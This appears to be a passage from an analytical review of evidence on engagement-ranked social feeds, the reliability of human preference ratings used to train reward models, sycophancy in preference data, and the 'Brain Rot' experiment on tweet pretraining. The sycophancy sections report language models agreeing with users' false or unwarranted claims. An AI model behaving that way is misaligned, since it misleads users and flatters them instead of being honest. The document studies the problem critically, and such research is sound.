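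For the main study, 662 American users shared their screens on a video call and went through the first 60 posts in their News Feed. They rated each post from a person rather than a company on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see). Research assistants noted the apparent race of each author. Of these users, 436 also rated how familiar they found each person in 60 friend suggestions. The researchers repeated the study with 200 recruits in India, where they compared Hindus with Muslims.

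The table below shows how many slots higher each algorithm placed people from the user's own group, after adjusting for the user's ratings. Standard errors are in brackets. The last column can be calculated from the other two if their errors are independent.

| | News Feed | People You May Know | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, by race | 1.19 (0.21) | −0.24 (0.22) | 1.43 (0.30) |
| United States, reweighted to match the population | 1.19 (0.42) | 0.35 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.61) |
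| India, by religion | 1.11 (0.40) | 0.15 (0.35) | 0.96 (0.53) |

News Feed favoured the user's own group in all three analyses. The effect was modest, about one slot in 60. In the American sample, 19.2% of own-race posts were among the first ten, compared with 16.9% of other posts. In India, the researchers could not detect such a difference.

The evidence that the two algorithms differ is weaker than it looks. Finding a significant gap in News Feed but not in friend suggestions does not establish a difference between them, because the second estimate might be only slightly smaller or much noisier. The difference between the two gaps is clear in the unweighted American sample, but in India its p-value is about 0.07. The American sample was young, mostly female and about 40% Asian, and reweighting it to match the population raises the p-value to about 0.17.

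Even a firm difference between the two algorithms would not show that deliberation caused it, because they do different jobs and Facebook has not disclosed exactly what goes into either. Friend suggestions may depend heavily on mutual friends, which would give users' habits less influence. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate deliberation. They also adjusted for different things for the two algorithms, since a person can be familiar without being someone the user wants to add. If people know more members of their own group, adjusting for familiarity could hide favouritism. That doesn't seem to have happened in the United States, where the average position of own-race and other suggestions was almost the same without adjustment (30.4 and 30.3).

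Politeness may also have affected users' ratings. Someone who feels uneasy about skipping posts from friends of another race might rate those posts higher, which would make News Feed look more biased than it is. But the researchers did not tell participants that the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked had guessed. To hide a preference, participants would also have had to keep a running tally over dozens of posts. Agan and colleagues add that politeness should have distorted the answers about friend suggestions too. This argument is weaker, since it is hardly rude to say that you don't recognise someone.

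A comparison with users' recent activity is harder to interpret. Own-group posts made up 44.7% of the posts that users most wanted to see, but 59.9% of those that about 100 users had recently liked, reacted to or commented on. Agan and colleagues take this as a sign that users' behaviour is more biased than their preferences. But own-group members wrote 60% of all the posts by people in the main sample, so users may have reacted to posts roughly in proportion to what they saw.

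The audits give good evidence that users' own ratings do not explain how News Feed ranked posts. Hasty clicks are a plausible cause, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the first film experiment.

### When people consume more than they want

People's choices can diverge from their considered preferences even without prejudice. Kleinberg and colleagues model a user looking at a stream of posts or videos as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, in which case the user continues automatically. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self stays interested in the session after each item with probability q. Items are worth v on average while it is interested and nothing afterwards. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

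A session therefore has two parts. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The user then continues until the impulsive self loses interest, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Adding the parts gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self does not open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The table shows some cases with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

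| Content | p | q | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Holds the user's interest longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish | 0.70 | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that records only session length cannot distinguish the second row from the third, because both changes raise the average session from five items to six. But one change makes the user better off and the other worse off. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, sessions get longer until p passes about 0.71, when the user quits. This would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

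Moreish content can benefit the user. Suppose the more tempting items are also better, so that v = 1.5 + p. The user's benefit rises with p until p is about 0.55, then falls to zero at about 0.87, where sessions are longest. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's interests only until p reaches about 0.55.

The platform in this model aims to help its users and sells no advertising. It harms them only because it misinterprets their behaviour, and more session data would not correct the error. Real platforms often have other information, including surveys. The model also assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the user's true preferences, so it cannot be evidence that they are.

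### Anger and replies on Twitter and X

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether engagement-based feeds give people what they say they want. They studied 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

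The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger, and its political tweets 0.75 more. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall (0.06), but they rated its political tweets lower than the recent ones (−0.18). Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so for political content, higher engagement went with lower ratings from users.

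Milli and colleagues next took the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated and simulated a feed of the ten the user wanted most. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side than the algorithm's feed did, and about the same amount towards the other side.

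This differs from the Facebook audits, where users' stated preferences showed no favouritism by race. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate. If so, training on considered preferences could reduce racial bias in a feed but increase political one-sidedness. But their pool of tweets was small, and the engagement algorithm had selected about half of it. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from political opponents if there had been more of them.

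Even the seemingly considered choice to follow an account depends on the algorithm. Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved some political opinions to the right, while switching it off had no comparable effect. A likely reason is that people had followed accounts the algorithm showed them and still saw those accounts after it was switched off. The chronological feed therefore reflects past recommendations as well as users' own choices, and comparisons with it, including Milli and colleagues' own, may understate the algorithm's influence.

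Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, looked at which kinds of engagement cause the algorithm to promote posts that conflict with users' values. They asked 715 American users of X about their values, using a standard list of 19 that includes tolerance and hedonism, and collected their feeds in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to reflect their values, but posts the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them.

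Replies seem to be largely responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but often replied to things they objected to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from likes, which were far more common. The conflict was more than four times larger for Democrats than for Republicans, the researchers report in Fast Company Middle East. They think this is because Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to. The study is observational, and Epstein told 404 Media that X may simply carry more right-wing content. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that angry replies had caused people to see more infuriating posts. He said the company had since given much more weight to predicted replies to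 friends' posts, which had greatly reduced the problem.

Likes indicated what people valued better than replies did, even though writing a reply takes more time and intention. Slower behaviour is therefore not always a better signal for algorithms than quick behaviour, and a developer who trusted replies more because they take more effort would have made the feed worse. Some angry replies are surely unreflective, and Epstein himself speaks of knee-jerk reactions, but even a carefully argued rebuttal is weak evidence that its author wants to read more posts like the one it rebuts.

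### An experiment with purpose-built feeds

Studies of X cannot fully separate the effect of optimising for engagement from other things the company does to its feed. On Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, researchers could write the algorithms themselves. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second showed the newest posts first. The third reduced the influence of toxic posts and of people who post very often, and favoured posts likely to lead to constructive discussion. *Nature* reviewed the design before the experiment began, which made it harder for the researchers to choose a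 favourable analysis afterwards.

The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content*. Users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents, but their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly over the two months. After the election, users of the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

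Because the researchers built the feeds and assigned them at random, this is the best evidence that optimising for engagement is enough by itself to amplify outrage. It is weaker evidence on whether people wanted the outrage, since enjoyment of a platform as a whole is a crude measure of that. The results also may not generalise, because Bluesky's users lean left and the study took place around an election.

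### Correcting for unreflective clicks

Agan and colleagues propose two ways to correct a feed. One is to ask a small sample of users what they want to see and compare their answers with their clicks. The platform can then use a post's recorded features to predict how far clicks are likely to exceed or fall short of preference, and adjust the ranking of every post. The platform doesn't need to survey everyone or decide in advance which groups might suffer from bias.

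The other method compares two kinds of recorded behaviour, one more automatic than the other, such as pausing over a post and sharing it, so it needs no stated preferences. If the two systematically suggest different preferences for some type of post, the difference may indicate the direction of the bias. The platform can then extrapolate from the more automatic behaviour through the less automatic one towards a considered preference. Agan and colleagues asked 576 people about their habits on seven platforms and found that people reported giving much more thought to some actions than to others on the same platform, so platforms would have many pairs to compare.

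The method assumes that less automatic behaviour is closer to what people want, but evidence from X shows that this is not true of replies. A platform that extrapolated from likes towards replies would promote the posts that people object to. To avoid this, it would first have to check each behaviour against what users say they want, which would require at least some survey data.

Ranking political posts by users' survey answers may favour the user's own side. As a remedy, Milli and colleagues took tweets that a user had rated equally and ranked those without hostility to political opponents first. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving users more posts from their own side. However, the method does more than satisfy users' preferences, because users expressed no preference between the tied tweets and the designers chose to favour civility.

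Another option is to let people set the goals of their feed directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users choose how much weight to give to different values. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people were able to use these controls to build feeds that reflected their values, and these feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones. Epstein's team at Stanford has built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds in a similar way. He worries that such tools could leave people seeing only content they agree with. He suspects that many people want to see a range of views, but says he has no data on this.

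## Ratings given without a settled opinion

Someone who compares two chatbot answers knows she is giving a judgement, unlike someone scrolling through a feed. But a rating task usually requires an answer from everyone, including people who have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI developers have worked hard on ways to combine people's ratings but have made almost no effort to check whether the ratings reflect preferences at all.

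### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four kinds, according to what lies behind them.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were often only weakly correlated, as if many of them had answered at random. Jon Krosnick, who studies survey methods, later explained that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can greatly change the distribution of answers.

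A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, based on whatever the question draws attention to. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out this idea in 1995. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that people may choose option A over option B and still give B the higher value on a numerical scale. People also choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% mortality rate. Constructed preferences still carry some information. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable.

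The rating process can produce measurement artifacts, for instance when a rater misunderstands the scale or rates an answer without reading it. Raters may also interpret the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean comforting. Both can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them again will not reveal the problem.

A genuine preference, even a weak one, stays much the same over time and under different wordings, and it predicts what the person chooses.

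Whether a rater thinks carefully does not determine which of these categories a rating belongs to. A conscientious rater can study two equally good greetings for ten minutes and still prefer neither, while someone who instantly rejects an insulting answer may hold a settled view. Non-attitudes and constructed preferences are also hard to tell apart, because both can produce the same erratic scores. Ghafouri and colleagues separate them by asking whether the content gives anyone a plausible reason to prefer a high or low score.

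### What a reward model learns from empty comparisons

The earlier formula for turning a difference in scores into a probability of choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a share p of raters choose A over B, the best-fitting score difference is r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose that 90% of the people who have an opinion prefer A to B. If every rater has an opinion, the difference between the reward model's scores for A and B is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. If 40% of raters have no opinion and choose at random, the share choosing A falls to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, and the difference falls to about 1.0. The reward model still ranks A first, but by a much smaller margin. It would learn the same scores from a group in which everyone had a firm opinion and 26% preferred B.

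Raters without an opinion may favour the first answer, the longer one or the one with more familiar wording, rather than choosing at random. Suppose that 60% of raters have an opinion, and 60% of those prefer the shorter of two answers. The other raters pick the longer answer 70% of the time. The share choosing the shorter answer is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48, so the reward model gives the longer answer a higher score, although most raters with an opinion prefer the shorter one. Collecting more ratings would reduce random error but would not correct this bias.

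Length seems to affect ratings. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and score the answers. Among about 30,000 opening answers, each extra 100 characters was associated with a score 2.7 points higher on a 100-point scale. The longer answers may also have been better. Length and the other features of style and phrasing that the researchers tested explained only about 6% of the variation in scores between them.

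### Asking the same person again

The most direct test of a settled preference is to repeat the question after a delay. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later they repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

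If every choice were either a settled preference or a coin toss, agreement of 68% would mean that only 36% of the choices were settled, since coin tosses agree half the time. The true share may well be higher, because participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a disagreement. The figure for "slightly better" judgements is very uncertain because there were only 29 of them. The researchers nevertheless decided to train and test their own model only on the clearer preferences.

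Most preference datasets do not allow such a test, because people rarely rate the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore looked for near-repeats in two datasets that asked each person for many scores. One was PRISM, where people rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each rating was recorded as a score out of 100, which people did not see. The other was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

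Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to convert the text to vectors, and paired items whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

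Many of these differences do not look like contradictions, because in 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, the person was scoring two answers that differed at least slightly. The other 65 pairs involved identical answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues also state that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. This figure probably comes from a different pool of pairs. In a robustness check in their appendix, which uses the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 pairs of opening answers in PRISM in which different models responded to the same message. Most of the 43,933 pairs may therefore be of this kind, in which case raters who scored a good answer above a bad one were doing what the task required.

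The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs equivalent, but thought one prompt was more harmful in each of the other four. In one of those four, the first prompt asked how a school records grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Raters who scored the second prompt much higher agreed with the researchers. The category definitions and percentages in the paper's appendix imply that 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs of ratings were of this kind.

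Under a stricter and more informative classification, 78 of the 673 pairs of ratings (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent. For the three equivalent pairs, this meant that the two ratings differed by more than 30 points, which happened 16.7% of the time. For the four unequal pairs, it meant that the ratings were in the wrong order by more than 15 points, which happened 7.9% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. The two versions averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording seems to have shifted many people's ratings in the same direction.

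Even this measure depends on where people's scores fall on the scale. Only 5% of raters gave very different scores to two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24% for the reactor prompts. The average score for both Goldman Sachs questions was about 6, so most people's two scores had little room to differ. Someone who rates everything near 0 or near 100 will look consistent whether or not they have thought about the questions.

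### The 44 repeated exchanges

Ghafouri and colleagues manually classified the 44 inconsistent pairs in PRISM in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. The scores within each pair differed by 35 points on average.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
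| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A model repeating the user's message word for word | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A model agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

A settled opinion about the reply to "Hello" could hardly justify all three scores. But the 57% is a share of cases that the researchers had selected for being inconsistent, so it is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. Kirk and colleagues also examined a different set of repeats, coincidentally also 44, in which a participant had received identical answers to the same prompt. These were selected regardless of the scores given. The median difference between the scores was 1 point, and the mean was 5.8. When different people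 rated the same exchange, their scores were 35 points apart on average. Most people therefore scored identical answers almost identically, and much of the variation in PRISM comes from differences between people, including how they use the slider.

However, most of Kirk and colleagues' participants saw the identical answers together, which made it easy to give them matching scores. Many of the answers that Ghafouri and colleagues describe as rated on different occasions may also have been shown together. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed people two answers from the same model at once, and short answers can easily be identical. In one example, where the identical answers scored 100 and 50, the model accepts the user's thanks and mentions the investment advice it has just given. That exchange is unlikely to have happened twice, and if the two answers appeared together, the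 different scores cannot reflect a change of opinion over time. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, so some people may have left a slider where it was.

The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues identified non-attitudes largely by asking whether the content gave any plausible basis for a preference. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in this category, then treat the strong link between content and category as support for their scheme. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

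### Do inconsistent raters change the verdicts?

The most striking figure in the paper is that removing highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Here "inconsistent" no longer refers to repeated or reworded items. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

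inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's scores.

They interpreted a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. They then split the raters at the median ratio and repeatedly drew groups of five, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the group scored it above 50.

The appendix reports that verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the groups came only from the steadier half of the raters, and on 11 when they came only from the other half. The published figure probably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28, or 18.7%. If so, removing the less consistent raters changes about one verdict in nine rather than almost one in five. The share would probably be lower still for ordinary prompts, because Li and colleagues chose borderline ones. They aimed for 64% of the prompts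 to come from the middle three of eleven levels of harm, where a small shift in scores can reverse a majority.

The ratio is a poor measure of whether people have opinions. Suppose a theme has five prompts, ranging from a fairly innocent question to a dangerous request. Ann scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Beth scores them 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100. Both would give the same scores again tomorrow. The variance is 800 for Ann and 16 for Beth. If random sets of each woman's scores also have an average variance of 800, Ann's ratio is 1 and Beth's is 0.02. Ann therefore appears to have no real preferences, although she distinguishes between the prompts more finely than Beth.

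Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters were also more lenient. The steadier half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a person's ratio and mean score was −0.65. They conclude that unstable judgements bias the data towards permissiveness. But much of the link could be explained by the fact that people who score most harmful themes near 100 have little room to vary within them. Dividing by each person's usual variance does not fully correct for this, as Beth's case shows.

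In their statistical model, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much of the variance in the ratio as differences between people did, which is also what one would expect if some themes contain a wider range of prompts. A developer who filtered raters by this ratio might remove lenient people with stable views.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model on the filtered data, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve one.

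### Would better statistics or more ratings be enough?

One alternative view that Ghafouri and colleagues address is that developers can handle unreliable ratings with a richer statistical model, for instance by estimating how noisy each rater is. They reply that different kinds of response need different remedies. Non-attitudes should be discarded, the questions that produce constructed preferences should be improved, and the rating process should be repaired where it causes artifacts. This is persuasive, since a developer cannot tell from a noise estimate which remedy is needed. They add that standard noise models work poorly when ratings are biased towards permissiveness, but this point depends on the doubtful ratio.

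Averaging many ratings cancels out random errors, but it preserves any bias that raters without opinions share, as the example of the longer answers shows. The reactor prompts suggest that wording can create such a bias.

A simpler explanation for the contradictions is inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues counter that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and subject matter. But someone can pass a check and still skim later items, and people who skim may be especially easily swayed by an alarming word. The explanations are hard to separate without a record of how people worked, and even response times are only a rough guide to attention.

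They answer the objection that testing for consistency costs too much by arguing that repeating even a small share of the items would help. They expect human ratings to remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, even if developers increasingly train models on tasks that software can check. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in commercial preference data or how much they affect the resulting models.

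### Sycophancy and quick approval

A rater who cannot tell whether an answer is correct can still tell whether it agrees with the user. If raters favour answers that agree, training on their ratings may make a model sycophantic.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and used 23 features of the answers to predict which one people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Other things being equal, people also preferred truthful answers, and the two tendencies conflict only when the user is wrong.

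A larger study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), took into account that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. The model matched the majority verdict of three human judges on 92% of 299 test cases. The researchers then calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

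| Dataset | Who gave the ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a general taste for flattery is too simple an explanation, because much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is appropriate. They also summarise a 2026 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found that preferred answers were only slightly more sycophantic in four datasets.

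A weak preference for agreement can still matter. If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, people will often reward agreement for good reasons. A reward model that cannot distinguish valid claims from invalid ones may then learn to score agreement highly even when users are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the ratings to test it. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because people there favoured unwarranted validation. The datasets contain different questions and answers, so one cannot tell from the table how much of the contrast is due to the raters or their instructions.

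In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges instead of human ones. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, one judge rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models trained towards a value agreed with users inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained towards its opposite. After ten steps, the gap had been only 0.3 percentage points. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased it and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that training a model with a reward for supportiveness can lead to undue agreement, but not how often this happens in practice.

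The best-known case in a commercial product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal. OpenAI soon withdrew the update. Because the update combined several changes, the incident cannot show how much the clicks affected the model's behaviour.

Users rate answers only when they feel like it, and often before they can find out whether the advice works. A thumbs-up may express a genuine preference for an encouraging conversation, but it is a mistake to treat it as a judgement that the answer was correct or wise.

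Models can also become more sycophantic without any new ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user just before a question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The underlying tendency must come from earlier training, but how often users encounter sycophancy depends on the prompt as well as the preference data.

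Asking people to take longer before approving an answer may not help much. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. A user who believes something false can think carefully about an answer that confirms it and still approve. Extra time helps mainly when the user checks the claim, and a slow thumbs-up looks the same in the data whether or not they did.

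## Popular, short and careless text in pretraining

Developers who want to keep careless writing out of pretraining data have to filter by something they can count or classify, such as the length of a post. They often call the text they reject "junk".

### Four meanings of "junk"

The word can refer to at least four properties of a text:

- popularity: how many people liked, shared or answered it;
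- shortness: how few words or tokens it has;
- low semantic quality: whether its claims are false, exaggerated or empty;
- careless writing: whether the writer gave it little thought.

Careless text is written without much reflection, but short or popular text need not be. A weather service's storm warning may be short and very popular even though several forecasters checked every word. Someone may also type a 900-word complaint in a rage and get no reaction.

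Popularity is especially weak evidence of carelessness, because it measures readers' behaviour. Readers can react in a second to something that took days to write. Popularity also depends on how many followers the author has, and large accounts often belong to companies, newspapers and celebrities, some of whom pay people to draft their posts. Reaction counts usually include replies, and replies on X often come from people who object to the post.

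Shortness is slightly better evidence of carelessness than popularity is, since a short text takes less time to type, but slogans and headlines are also short and can be carefully written. Semantic quality is a property of the text itself, but carefully written text, such as propaganda, can still be false.

Popularity, brevity and carelessness are not closely related in practice. The first version of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, a study of tweets, reports a correlation of 0.08 between popularity and length, and 0.07 between popularity and quality as judged by a language model. The correlation between length and quality was 0.46, perhaps partly because the judge's instructions listed extreme brevity as a sign of junk.

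### The "Brain Rot" experiment

"Brain rot", Oxford University Press's word of the year for 2024, is the mental decline that supposedly comes from consuming too much trivial online content. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, tested whether something similar happens to language models.

They took a million public tweets and defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. For the second definition, they had the language model GPT-4o-mini sort tweets by content. Its instructions described conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam and boasts about exotic holidays as junk, and accurate, thoughtful or educational tweets as high quality. Each set of tweets contained about 1.2 million tokens.

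The second definition is rather noisy. In the first version of the study, three graduate students agreed with GPT-4o-mini's labels on 76% of a sample, and they rated about three in ten of the tweets it labelled junk as high quality.

The researchers used four models that had already been pretrained and post-trained, which were Meta's Llama 3 8B and three of Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They continued pretraining each model on the tweets for three passes, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 instructions with example answers so that it would still behave like an assistant. Olmo 3's pretraining set is almost five million times larger than the set of tweets. The experiment therefore tests the effect of training a finished model on a small amount of tweet text, which may differ from the effect of including tweets among trillions of other tokens during pretraining.

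Llama was the most sensitive of the four. In one test, the models reasoned step by step through ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Llama scored 72.1% after training on the control tweets and 57.2% after training on short, popular ones. It scored 71.2% after training on a mixture containing 20% junk, 69.3% with 50% and 64.1% with 80%. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text, its score fell from 89.7 to 71.0.

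For the Qwen models, the gap between the control and junk conditions ranged from 3.9 to 6.7 points on the science questions. On RULER it ranged from 0.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter model to 20.2 for the smallest model. The direction of the effect was consistent, but its size in Llama, the focus of most of the paper's analysis, was not typical.

Tweets that GPT-4o-mini judged to be junk did much less harm than short, popular tweets. Llama scored 67.7% on the science questions after training on junk alone and 76.6% after training on high-quality tweets alone. A mixture of 80% junk and 20% high-quality tweets was enough to remove the damage, with a score of 77.6%. The content of the tweets made almost no difference to results on AdvBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Llama's risk score was 84.4 after junk and 83.8 after high-quality tweets, compared with 61.4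 without training on tweets.

Few developers would train on junk tweets alone. Xing and colleagues calculate that social media and similar user-generated text made up about 17% of The Pile, a large public training set from 2020. In their experiment, making short, popular tweets 20% of the training data lowered the science score by less than one point relative to the control, although the other 80% was also tweets.

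### Junk tweets compared with other text

The control tweets are an odd standard of comparison. Twitter limited most posts to 140 characters until 2017 and to 280 for years afterwards. English prose has roughly four characters per token, so an ordinary tweet rarely reaches 100 tokens, and only 1.3% of the collected tweets did. Many of these probably contain strings of links, hashtags or usernames, which split into a lot of tokens. Exact duplicates made up 14.1% of the control tweets, compared with 5.1% of the short, popular ones. The control set should not be treated as a collection of carefully written short essays.

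The latest version of the study, from October 2026, adds two better comparisons, one with Llama trained on the same amount of C4 (a cleaned collection of ordinary web pages) and one with Llama trained on a random sample of tweets. In the table below, higher scores are better in the first two columns and worse in the third. The untouched model had the same 5,000-example fine-tuning as the others but no further pretraining.

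| Further pretraining | Science questions, with reasoning | Long texts (RULER) | Harmful requests (AdvBench risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long tweets with no reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Further training on short, popular tweets lowered a finished model's science score of 77.2 by 20 points. Ordinary web pages lowered it by 10.6 points, so about half of the drop from the tweets could be an effect of further training on any text. The web pages also lowered the score more than the long tweets did, which is hard to explain if the drop depends on the quality of the text.

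The pattern is different on long texts, where ordinary web pages did little harm and random tweets caused 17.5 points of the 22.9-point drop. Fewer than 3% of the tweets in the corpus had more than 500 reactions, but about half had 30 tokens or fewer. Most of the damage to performance on long texts therefore seems to come from training on short texts, whether or not they were popular.

The effect of junk also depended heavily on how strongly the researchers trained Llama on it. When they made each adjustment to Llama's parameters ten times larger, even the control tweets reduced its RULER score to 40.3. When they made the adjustments ten times smaller, it scored 87.6 after junk and 91.9 after control tweets. Junk was worse than control tweets at every setting.

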